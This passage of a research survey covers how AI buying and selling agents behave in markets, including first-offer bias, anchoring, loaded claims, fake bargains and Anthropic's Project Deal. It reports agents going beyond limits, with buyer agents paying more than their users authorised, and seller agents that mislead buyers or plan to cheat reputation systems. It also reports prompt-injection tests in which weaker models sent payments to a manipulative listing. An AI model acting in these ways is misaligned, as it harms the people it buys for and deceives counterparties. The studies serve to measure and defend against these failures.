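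Economists have worked out when a buyer should stop looking. In a model that Martin Weitzman published in the 1970s, each option is a closed box, and opening it costs something. Every box has a threshold *z*, the value at which the buyer would be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it shut:

expected value of max(0, *x* − *z*) = *c*

Here *x* is the unknown value inside the box and *c* is the cost of opening it. The buyer opens boxes from the highest threshold to the lowest and stops once the best value found exceeds the threshold of every unopened box.

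In the $20 order example, suppose one vendor has not yet replied. It is equally likely to quote $17, which would give the customer a utility of $23, or $27, which would give her $13. If waiting costs her 50 cents, the threshold is a utility of $22, because half of the $1 difference between $23 and $22 equals the cost. Her agent should therefore accept any offer of $18 or less without waiting. If its best offer is $24, which gives her $16, it should wait, because the expected gain is half of $7, or $3.50, which exceeds the 50-cent cost.

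Accepting the first offer can be the right policy. In the model of *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), a buyer examines firms in the best order and checks each one through a series of screens. A firm that passes all its screens is worth more than every other firm's threshold, so the buyer should purchase immediately. This depends on starting with the most promising firm, whereas an agent that takes whichever offer arrives first considers vendors in the order they respond. Because software loses almost nothing by waiting, it should usually be choosier than a busy person, unless the customer is in a hurry or the offer is about to expire.

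*CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that shop in online environments designed to steer them, found a similar habit, which the researchers call "premature search closure". They reviewed 200 randomly chosen sessions from request to purchase. In the failed sessions, the agent had often compared only a few visible options before buying a product that met the basic requirements. In the successful ones it had searched more widely, but agents in both groups frequently said they had searched enough. The researchers consider the habit reasonable if the first results are a fair sample of what is available, but harmful if someone else decides what appears first.

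Bansal and colleagues suggest that first-offer bias may reflect a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions over time, since it appeared in models from several companies. But all of these models ran inside the same kind of simple agent program, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and that program could be the cause. In other studies, models have also waited or bargained longer before agreeing. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), buyers and sellers post prices to each other in a shared market. Agents running on the larger GPT model mostly waited to trade until the gap between the two sides' prices had nearly closed, whereas those on the larger Gemini model traded while the gap was still about 50 cents. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargaining over supply contracts took almost three rounds on average to agree, when theory predicted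 little more than one. So whether the same kind of model takes the first offer or keeps bargaining may depend on the market.

### Anchoring on an opening price

First-offer bias determines when a buyer stops looking and who gets the sale. Anchoring is a different effect, in which the first price mentioned pulls the final price towards it. The office manager's agent could wait for three caterers' quotes and still overpay because it bargained down from a high asking price instead of starting from the usual price of a lunch.

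Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, measured anchoring by having language models bargain over a camera. In their simulation the seller always opens above the most the buyer would pay, so accepting the opening price is not a sensible choice. They changed the seller's opening price, and in a third version let the buyer name a price first. These were the average prices:

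| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

When the seller opened $30 lower for the same camera, the buyers paid between $5.40 and $14.80 less. For the two Pro models, the final price fell by more than two-fifths of the difference in the opening price.

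Opening the bargaining helped the two Pro models and hurt Flash, which paid more than it did in either of the other versions. A buyer who bids first can set a low anchor but can also name too high a figure, so always bidding first is a poor rule for an agent that opens badly. All three models were old by 2026, and the average prices exclude negotiations that ended without a sale, so these results are better evidence that anchoring occurs than of how large the effect is in current agents.

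An anchor can also influence people and agents outside the conversation where it appears. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, the first price posted influenced later offers from both sides of the market. Agents on the same side had to improve on that price to trade, so their response was unsurprising. But the opposing side's opening offers also clustered around it, even though those agents had no such constraint.

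Oh and colleagues also found buyers that undermined their own offers. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, offered $480, cut its offer to $475 and then to $450, and then agreed to $480. People usually raise their offers steadily until they reach a deal. A seller who sees a buyer lower its offer and then raise it again learns that the buyer's low offers mean little.

Their remedy is to have the buyer estimate the seller's costs. They show the agent examples of bargaining that people preferred, along with feedback on the share of the surplus it would keep:

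buyer's share = (most the buyer would pay − agreed price) ÷ (most the buyer would pay − seller's cost)

In one exchange, the agent guesses that the camera cost the seller about $400. If the buyer would pay up to $500, a price of $450 gives the buyer half the surplus, whatever the seller first asked. The estimate gives the agent a reference point that the seller did not choose.

However, the MERIT score that the researchers use as feedback also rewards a bigger drop from the opening price to the final one. For a $450 deal and a cost of $400, this part of the score is 0.67 if the seller opened at $550 and 0.58 if it opened at $520. The buyer does equally well in both cases, but the inflated opening makes the bargaining look better. A provider could mislead users in the same way by reporting how far its agent lowered a vendor's price.

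With the feedback, scores rose for most of the models tested, including recent ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Oh and colleagues did not repeat the opening-price test on these models, so the higher scores do not show that the feedback makes agents resist anchors.

### Waiting periods and simultaneous offers

The simplest remedy for first-offer bias is a waiting period. The office manager's agent could ask five caterers in the morning for quotes by noon, and compare them only when all five had answered or noon had passed. Her provider could set this up without the caterers' cooperation, either by putting it in the agent's instructions or by adding a separate program that blocks payment until one of those conditions is met. The block is safer if agents are bad at judging whether they have searched enough, as the sessions in *CAVEAT* suggest.

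Waiting can also hurt the buyer. A caterer may fill its last slot for Friday before noon, and a person with a burst pipe does not want her agent to spend all morning collecting quotes from plumbers. A sensible rule would let an agent buy early when the price is so low that a better one is unlikely, like the $18 offer in the earlier example. Even if one buyer's agent waits, vendors still have a reason to answer quickly as long as other buyers' agents buy from the first vendor to reply.

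A marketplace could remove that reason by releasing all offers together, like the directory in the earlier example that held caterers' quotes until noon. Even agents that wouldn't wait on their own would then see the alternatives. Bansal and colleagues tested neither remedy.

The closest evidence for simultaneous offers comes from hotel bookings. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels in New York, with the options side by side. In one, a three-star hotel near Times Square cost $148 a night and a four-star hotel cost $281. Kireyev ran every choice twice with the order reversed, to find out whether a model responded to the hotels or to their place in the list. Twenty-three models responded to the hotels. The other five, all small or weak, mostly took whichever came first, and would need a better model as well as a better market rule. (*A Cue's Hidden Price*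 (2026) found a strong preference for early options in another shopping test, so a marketplace should also shuffle the offers it releases.)

Kireyev's test included GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model in the Microsoft study, but it changed the order of a list that the agent could see in full. It does not show whether GPT-5.4 would wait for a second hotel's offer after receiving the first, and neither do the other 2026 studies discussed here. A proper repeat of Microsoft's test would make the third offer better by a known amount and tell one group of agents, but not another, that more offers were coming. A third group would receive all the offers at once, to distinguish accepting too early from comparing offers poorly.

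In Magentic Marketplace, customers did better when their agents chose from 3 search results than from 100. A marketplace that released a hundred quotes at noon might therefore prevent hasty choices but give agents too many offers to compare well. It could first remove vendors that cannot meet the request, as long as the filter does not favour vendors that pay to be included.

Sealed offers, which vendors cannot see before making their own, would also limit anchoring. If the first caterer publicly asks $95, the others may set their prices near that figure. Sealing the quotes would prevent this, although the $95 may still influence the buyer's agent once it opens them.

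Vendors might still quote more than they need. A marketplace could discourage this with what economists call a strategy-proof rule, under which vendors do best by quoting the lowest price they would accept. For example, it could award the lunch to the caterer with the lowest sealed quote but pay it the second-lowest price quoted. If three caterers honestly quote $60, $75 and $85 for the same job, the first wins and receives $75. It gains nothing by quoting more than $60, because its own quote doesn't set its price and it would lose the sale if it quoted above $75. The office manager pays $75 and doesn't have to bargain. But the rule works only if the lunches are comparable and the caterers do not collude.

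*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gives such rules some indirect support. It tested systems that match participants by their stated preferences, and found that strategy-proof rules worked even better with AI agents than with people. When a rule rewarded false statements, the agents made them thoroughly. Operators of agent marketplaces should therefore expect agents to exploit any flaw in the rules that people might overlook. The study covered matching, not negotiated purchases, and did not test waiting periods.

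Even when agents see every offer at once, their choices may not match their principals' preferences. In Kireyev's study, the models that responded to the hotels' qualities booked very different rooms from the same lists, at average prices from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini. For an extra point on a ten-point review scale, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 a night, while GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model from the same family, would pay about $500. A traveller who switched to Nano because it is cheaper to run could end up in more expensive hotels without changing her instructions. She can partly avoid this by stating how much more she would pay for a better hotel, because a budget alone leaves that choice to the model.

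## Can false or loaded claims change what a buyer agent buys?

Even an agent that waits for every offer has to rely on what sellers tell it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, invented awards, flattering wording and implausibly good ratings all changed what some agents bought. The leading models mostly ignored commands planted in listings, but several still accepted numbers in a listing that a cautious shopper would have doubted.

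### Four things a seller can send

Suppose a caterer's agent tells the office manager's agent that the kitchen prepares nut-free orders in a separate room. If this is true, it should affect the choice of caterer, so a defence that ignored everything sellers write would leave the manager worse off. Her agent needs to ask good questions and recognise which answers matter to her.

The caterer may also make a loaded appeal, a true statement phrased to have more effect than the fact deserves. "Nine in ten customers order again" sounds better than "one in ten never comes back", though both could describe the same customers. Fact-checking doesn't protect against this because the statement is true. The agent could instead compare every caterer on the same measure, such as reorder rate, and consider how much the office manager would pay for the difference.

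To catch an invented hygiene award, the agent has to check with someone other than the caterer, such as a directory that verifies awards. Weighing the claim carefully doesn't help, because a real award would deserve some weight. Penalties for lying would also discourage the caterer from inventing an award.

Instruction injection gives the agent a command instead of a reason to buy, so there may be nothing to fact-check. The defence is to build the agent so that it never treats a seller's text as instructions from the user. If the agent obeys anyway, the payment system can refuse purchases outside the user's mandate. A message that mixes a command with a false claim calls for fact-checking as well as these protections.

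### Invented awards and scares about rivals

Bansal and colleagues also used Magentic Marketplace to test false claims and prompt injection. They wrote five manipulative versions of a business's description and compared them with an honest one. One version included made-up official honours, such as a place in a well-known restaurant guide, another included a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third included a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The other two contained prompt injections, one basic and one stronger.

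The researchers then counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business. With GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average was typically below one. If three similar businesses were competing, as in the study's test of list position, buyers who ignored the claims would pay each of them about once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to any of the tactics. Gemini was weaker against the stronger injection in the restaurant market, where the average was 1.6. (The paper calls this a drop, although 1.6 is higher than the level it gives as typical.)

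GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and the smaller Qwen3 model did much worse. Prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Ordinary persuasion also led them to pay it more, and false claims about honours and popularity worked especially well on the two small open models. The larger Qwen3 model again rarely paid anyone, so its low payments to the manipulative business don't show that it resisted manipulation.

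The buyer agents could not look up awards or health inspections, so they could resist the claims only by giving them little weight. None of the descriptions mentioned a genuine award, so a model that ignores every award would score as well as a model that can spot false awards, even though its customers might want to know about real ones.

### The price of a loaded sentence

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measured loaded appeals in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. They call the extra price at that point the sentence's price-equivalent:

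price-equivalent = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½

Here *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the sentence when it costs *g* percent more. Each product came first in half the trials. These are the results for headphones:

| Sentence added to one product | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
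| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (the rival's text: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

The claim of 10,000 customers lets the seller charge GPT-4o's user about $17 more for a $130 pair of headphones. Counting choices at equal prices would not have shown this, because GPT-4o picked the product with that claim in all 144 trials but also picked a product with a neutral extra sentence almost every time. The neutral sentence lost its advantage once the price rose by about 2 percent.

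Some of this influence may be reasonable, because a popular product may be a good one and experts may know more than the listing includes. GPT-4o also partly considered whether the experts were relevant. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9 percent on a coffee machine, while one from suitable experts was worth 21.6 percent.

The return-rate sentences are harder to excuse because both products had the same return rate. GPT-4o's preference for the more positive wording would have cost its user about $29 on the $130 headphones. Rewriting a percentage as a fraction did not affect its choice, though, so rewording alone was not enough to sway it.

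The percentages also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet, too, favored the product that experts recommended, but it switched when that product cost slightly more. The study used only six pairs of products in each of two categories and mostly one wording per tactic, so the ranking of the tactics is more reliable than the exact figures.

### Position, ratings and endorsements

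Some influences on an agent come from the marketplace and other customers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop, randomised each product's position and badges, and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made almost 4,000 choices.

For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time, single changes had these effects:

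| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains the shop's "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price rises by 10 percent | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

(The last row is a calculation from the study's estimates of price sensitivity.)

The estimates also show how much more a seller could charge after each change without losing sales:

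price increase = e^(effect of the change ÷ price sensitivity) − 1

For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge has an effect of 1.060 and price sensitivity is 1.623, so the badge offsets a 92 percent higher price. An extra tenth of a star offsets a price about a third higher, and twice as many reviews offset a price 19 percent higher.

All three models gave little weight to advertising but favored products with the shop's endorsement badge. That is sensible if the shop awards the badge on merit. But if the shop sold the badge, it could steer these agents more effectively than with ads tagged "Sponsored".

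A product's position strongly affected how often the agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner instead produced half that increase. Moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17 percent price increase for Gemini.

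Position bias remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a ranked text list, although Gemini now favoured third place. Instructing the agents to ignore position made little difference. When the instruction also told them to prioritise price, they became more sensitive to price and the badge influenced them less, but they still showed some position bias. Stating preferences therefore corrects only part of an agent's behaviour, and the marketplace has to address position bias.

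By contrast, the order of search results barely affected GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Bansal and colleagues' tests. Those agents could message the businesses before deciding, whereas the agents in the mock shop chose directly from the page. The smaller Qwen3 model, however, chose the last of three identical businesses 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors.

Position may matter most when an agent has little else to base its choice on. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, GPT-4o took the first option in 56 percent of all trials, but in about 65 percent when the added sentence had little effect. Being first was worth at most 3.2 percent of the price with models that responded strongly to price, and over 80 percent with two small models that barely responded to it.

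Sellers can also use agents to find out what leads buyer agents to choose a product. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the tests showed no statistically significant change, but one phone case gained 23.6 points with Gemini. A better description can help buyers as well as the seller, but market share alone does not show whether buyers benefited here.

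### The fake bargain

An agent that favors low prices, high ratings and many reviews is vulnerable to a seller who fakes all three. In November 2026, an article in Search Engine Journal described a test that sent nine models on 6,156 shopping trips for Christmas presents such as candles, slippers and air fryers.

Each trip offered ten invented listings. On 3,240 of the trips, one listing was a fake bargain with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews, at a fifth to a quarter of the usual price. The fake candle cost $6, for example, while the others cost $24 to $40. The agents bought the fake 37 percent of the time:

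| Company | Top model | Middle model | Fast, cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus, 0% | Claude Sonnet, 57% | Claude Haiku, 60% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, 16% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol, 22% | GPT-6.1 Terra, 48% | GPT-6 Luna, 39% |

Claude Opus avoided the fake on all 360 of its trips. But those trips covered only six kinds of present and one kind of fake, so the result does not show that Opus would avoid a subtler fake.

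Agents bought the fake 65 percent of the time when it came first in the list and 34 percent when it came anywhere else. The shopper's request also mattered. Agents bought the fake on 19 percent of trips when she stated no preference, 40 percent when she asked for the very best and 53 percent when she asked for the best value.

On the trips without a fake, a listing with a 4.9 rating won 78 percent of purchases, one with a genuinely lower price won 16 percent, and one with an award won 25 of 2,915. These agents seem to have relied far more on ratings than on boasts, which fits the large effect that a tenth of a star had in the mock shop.

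Another listing contained a prompt injection. Buyer agents chose it on only 14 of the 6,156 trips, all of them with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. This is encouraging, but the study tested only one injection, and sellers could try others.

The experiment, by a single author, used fixed listings, so no seller agent answered questions or adapted its pitch. It also tested the models directly, without the checks that a shopping app might add.

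### Why a suspicion may not stop a purchase

The agents wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those cases (43 percent) they bought the fake anyway. If all 315 doubts arose on trips with a fake, agents that voiced no doubt bought it about 36 percent of the time. These figures give no sign that voicing a doubt protected the shopper. They also don't show that doubt encourages buying, because the comparison mixes different models, including some whose reasoning is hidden.

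Claude Sonnet's explanation for buying a fake air fryer suggests one reason. It wrote that the low price could be a trap, "but nothing in the data points to that". The seller had supplied the data, so the lack of warning signs was weak evidence that the seller was honest, but Claude Sonnet treated it as enough to buy.

An agent may also have judged the risk worth taking. Suppose a candle is worth $40 to the shopper and an honest seller charges $30, which leaves her $10 better off. The $6 listing leaves her $34 better off if it is genuine and $6 worse off if it is not. If *p* is the chance that it is genuine, the cheap listing is at least as good a bet when:

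34*p* − 6(1 − *p*) ≥ 10, or *p* ≥ 0.4

By this calculation, an agent could think the listing was probably fake and still buy from it. But the calculation leaves out the risk of stolen card details or a missing Christmas present. It also assumes that the agent must decide alone, when the agent could have asked the shopper. In the 315 cases where agents had doubts, they asked a question ten times, always about the size of the slippers.

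Models have failed to act on their doubts outside shopping too. In a Stanford test described in the Search Engine Journal article, researchers put small false details into questions about the day's news. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged the false detail 78 percent of the time but answered correctly only 46 percent of the time. Spotting an error and deciding how to respond to it appear to be partly separate skills.

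A provider could add a rule outside the model, such as requiring approval for any item that costs less than half the typical price. This would have caught every fake in the test, but it would also interrupt some genuine clearance sales, and dishonest sellers would learn to price just above the threshold. Making agents act on the doubts they already write down would have helped less, because they wrote none before almost 90% of their purchases of fakes.

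A marketplace could also check that reviews come from real purchases. That would stop invented ratings but not a seller that earns a good reputation and then abuses it. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) looked for such plans among seller agents in a simulated market where buyers could judge sellers only by reputation. Without being told to exploit the system, all the seller agents planned to cheat near the end, when a bad reputation could no longer hurt them, and 43 percent planned to take advantage of the early rounds, before buyers' feedback had caught up. These figures measure plans rather than completed frauds, but they suggest that buyer agents should not treat even genuine ratings as a guarantee.

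### Do more capable models resist better?

Each company's top model bought the fake bargain least often, but the middle models from Google and OpenAI bought it more often than those companies' cheaper ones. The author suspects that something specific in Claude Opus's training made it do so much better than Claude Sonnet, but this is a guess.

A buyer agent that resists one tactic may not resist another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored invented awards and scares in Magentic Marketplace, but a Claude Sonnet model bought most of the fake bargains. This may be because an award in a description looks like advertising, while a false rating appears in the same field as an honest one.

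A more capable model can even be more susceptible. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, the experts' recommendation was worth 19.8 percent to GPT-4o and 8.4 percent to the smaller GPT-4o mini. The cheerful return-rate sentence was worth 22.3 percent and 1.6 percent, respectively. GPT-4o was also much more sensitive to price, so indifference to price cannot explain these differences. Perhaps the larger model picks up more of what a sentence implies, including implications that should not affect the price.

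Allouah and colleagues found that newer agents were better at simple tasks with one clearly best product but still had position biases, which changed from version to version. So an update could fix one weakness and introduce another. Better models seem to be the main reason that injection fails more often, which supports the competence view. The case for market rules is stronger for fake ratings, because a marketplace, unlike the buyer agent, can see who bought what.

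### Sellers that argue back

Unlike a fixed listing, a seller agent can answer objections. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models bargain over groceries for up to six rounds. In each round, the buyer and seller each named a price and sent a message. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

In one version, the seller knew both reservation prices while the buyer knew only a range for the seller's. This should have favoured the seller. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated the sellers' honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so the sellers were often misleading. One seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price.

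The buyers were slightly too trusting, according to the same judge, but they still got the better deal. They kept between 58 and 70 percent of the surplus, compared with 50 to 56 percent when both sides knew everything. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the sellers' claims were not credible enough to move the price, while the sellers conceded towards the buyers' offers, so anchoring apparently affected the price more than lying did.

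These buyers faced one seller and argued only about price, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a caterer's agent could persuade the office manager's agent not to contact a rival, or to accept a kitchen that handles nuts. Testing that would require seller agents that answer a buyer's doubts about quality, and honest competitors the buyer could choose instead.

Training a small Qwen model solely to increase its profit as a seller raised its prices by 35 or 47 percent of the surplus, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty scores. With the more aggressive method, the average price was higher than the most the buyer was supposed to pay. A spending limit enforced outside the buyer agent would have blocked sales above that maximum.

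## Does the party with the stronger agent get the better price?

For a week in December 2025, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at Anthropic. People whose agents ran on the company's best model sold for more and bought for less than people whose agents ran on its smallest, by roughly $2.50 a deal. Both groups rated their deals equally fair. Experiments with other companies' models also found that a better agent can get a better price, but which model is better can depend on whether it is buying or selling.

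### Four copies of one market

The employees were all volunteers from the San Francisco office. Each had a budget of $100. Anthropic paid this afterwards as a gift card, plus what the person's agent had earned and minus what it had spent. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's standing instructions.

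The agents then traded in Slack, the company's messaging system. Software gave them turns at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in or approve a purchase.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged those goods in person. They learned which market was real and how the four differed only after answering a survey.

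In one deal between two Opus agents, the buyer's agent, acting for an employee named Rowan, asked for a bicycle and said it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent offered a folding bike that needed repairs for about $75. Rowan's agent countered with $55, and they settled on $65. When a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer in another market, it got $38. Rowan's agent in the $65 deal told sellers how much it could pay even though it ran on Opus, the stronger model.

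### Comparing people and items with themselves

A snowboard will sell for more than a bag of ping-pong balls whichever model sells it, so Anthropic compared each person's results across the two mixed markets. People completed 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.001). Items were also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

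More deals are not always better. In the real market, an Opus agent bought an employee the exact snowboard he already owned.

The simplest price comparison uses the 44 items that sold through Opus in one mixed market and through Haiku in the other. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 for it and got $35. If the ruby is one of the 44 items, its $30 difference accounts for almost a fifth of the total difference of about $160.

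The buyer's model affects the price too. To separate the two effects, Anthropic fitted a regression to all 782 deals in the four markets:

price = usual price of the item + difference between markets + *a* × (seller has Opus) + *b* × (buyer has Opus) + chance

For the same item, a seller with Opus received an estimated $2.68 more than a seller with Haiku (*a* = $2.68), and a buyer with Opus paid an estimated $2.45 less than a buyer with Haiku (*b* = −$2.45). These estimates depend on the 161 items that sold at least twice, because an item that sold only once offers no comparison. The median price was $12 and the average was $20.05, so each effect was about an eighth of the average price.

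The regression includes only completed deals, and the agents chose which deals to pursue. Anthropic acknowledges that this could exaggerate the effect on price if Opus agents found better opportunities. Their principals would still benefit, but from better searching rather than better bargaining.

The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the regression's $2.45 estimate for the buyer's model, probably in part because the two averages cover different items. Haiku might also do especially badly against Opus, which the regression would not capture because it just adds the effects of the buyer's and seller's models. The regression's estimate is therefore a safer guide to what a buyer loses by having the weaker model.

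### Could people tell which agent had served them better?

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets and rated individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Opus users rated their satisfaction with their deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain.

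The survey also asked participants to rank their four sets of purchases and sales. Twenty-eight of them had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* adds in its headline that "the losers don't even notice". The survey supports a weaker claim, because with only 28 people it could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for a standard test to rule out chance. The true share who prefer Opus could be anywhere from about two-fifths to three-quarters.

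People who preferred their Haiku results may also have had good reasons. In the real market, each person took part in an average of five or six deals, counting purchases and sales, so at about $2.50 a deal, the weaker model would cost someone around $14 in total. A person might reasonably give up that much to get a book she wanted instead of a plush toy.

But the participants, unlike ordinary customers, could see how the other agents had done with the same belongings. The office manager can't tell from her $92 bill what a better agent would have paid.

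Even seeing both prices would not help her much over a few purchases. We calculate from the average difference across the 44 items and its p-value that the gap between the Opus and Haiku prices typically varied by about $9 from item to item. With five comparisons, the margin of uncertainty (one standard error) would be about $4, larger than the $3.64 difference she was trying to detect. She would need around 50 comparisons for a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

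A principal therefore can't judge an agent's bargaining by how satisfied she feels, and other customers can't judge it from her review. A provider that switched its users to a cheaper, weaker model might receive no more complaints than before. In Anthropic's survey, 46 percent said they would pay for a service like this one, but they would not necessarily pay the provider whose agent bargains best.

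Individuals cannot measure how good their agents are, but providers and consumer organisations could, by giving the same tasks to different agents and pooling the results of many users. A second quote would show the office manager only whether this lunch is overpriced.

The experiment has several limits. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and one told his agent that he wanted people to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". The sums were small, which gave people little reason to examine their deals closely. Anthropic made both models and also ran and analysed the experiment. It says it did not make the market especially competitive, whereas businesses may deploy agents under very different incentives.

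### Cars, electronics and houses

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated more expensive purchases. Nine models bargained over 50 products, including vehicles, electronics and property. Each model bought from and sold to every other model and itself. Both agents were given the retail price. The buyer agent was also given a budget, and the seller agent was given the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

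To put a price on having the weaker agent, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as strong and three other models as weak. They then compared 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal:

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Discount from retail | Amount paid, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% more |
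| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% more |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | 7% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% | 8% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% less |

Paying 2 percent more may sound minor, but GPT-3.5 got only half the discount that DeepSeek-R1 did. On a $30,000 car, that would be about $900 off instead of $1,830. (The average payment in the study was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties dominate the last column.)

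A seller's costs don't fall when its agent bargains badly, so its profit falls by a larger percentage than the price. Zhu and colleagues understate this loss when they describe the lower payments as reduced profit for the seller. Suppose the car cost the dealer $24,000. At a 6.1 percent discount the dealer makes about $4,170, and at 17.4 percent it makes about $800, so a 12 percent drop in price cuts the profit by about four-fifths.

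The seller's model influenced the price much more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. The buyer's model may have mattered less here than in Project Deal, where the two effects were almost equal, because retail prices limited how much a weak buyer could lose. DeepSeek-R1 gave only a 6.1 percent discount even to an equally strong buyer, so a weaker buyer could do at most 6.1 points worse without paying more than the retail price.

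When the budget was 20 percent above the retail price, every buyer model sometimes paid more than the retail price, except the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's newer GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3. The seller's agent often asked about the budget early on, and the buyer's agent answered, despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary. The seller's agent then made an offer close to the budget instead of the retail price, and the buyer's agent accepted.

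Buyer agents with the largest budgets got discounts almost 9 percentage points smaller than those with the smallest. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents with plenty of money settle too early. Part of the difference arises because a buyer whose budget is 20 percent below the retail price needs at least a 20 percent discount to stay within it. But that can't explain why some agents paid more than the retail price.

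Other agents exceeded their users' budgets. Qwen2.5 7B agreed to pay more than its user had authorised 11.8 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 6.3 percent of the time. Stronger models were generally more careful, but OpenAI's o3, which got the best prices overall, still exceeded its budget 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. A user who chose an agent only for its prices would therefore still need a spending limit that the agent could not override.

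Getting a good price on each completed deal can also mean completing too few. As sellers, o3 and GPT-4o mini closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-4.1 made the most total profit, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, by balancing price against the chance of a sale. Some buyers made the opposite mistake of not walking away, and kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the 30-round limit ended the conversation. This happened most often with Qwen2.5 7B on a low budget.

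The best of these models were at least a year old by late 2026, and GPT-3.5 was much older. Newer agents may make fewer of these errors, but we still would not know which party gets the better price when two of them negotiate.

### Why the best buyer may be a poor seller

*Model tier* means a model's rank within its company's range, from small and cheap to large and capable. Project Deal compared two tiers from one company. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compared both tiers and companies, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. It did not include Claude.

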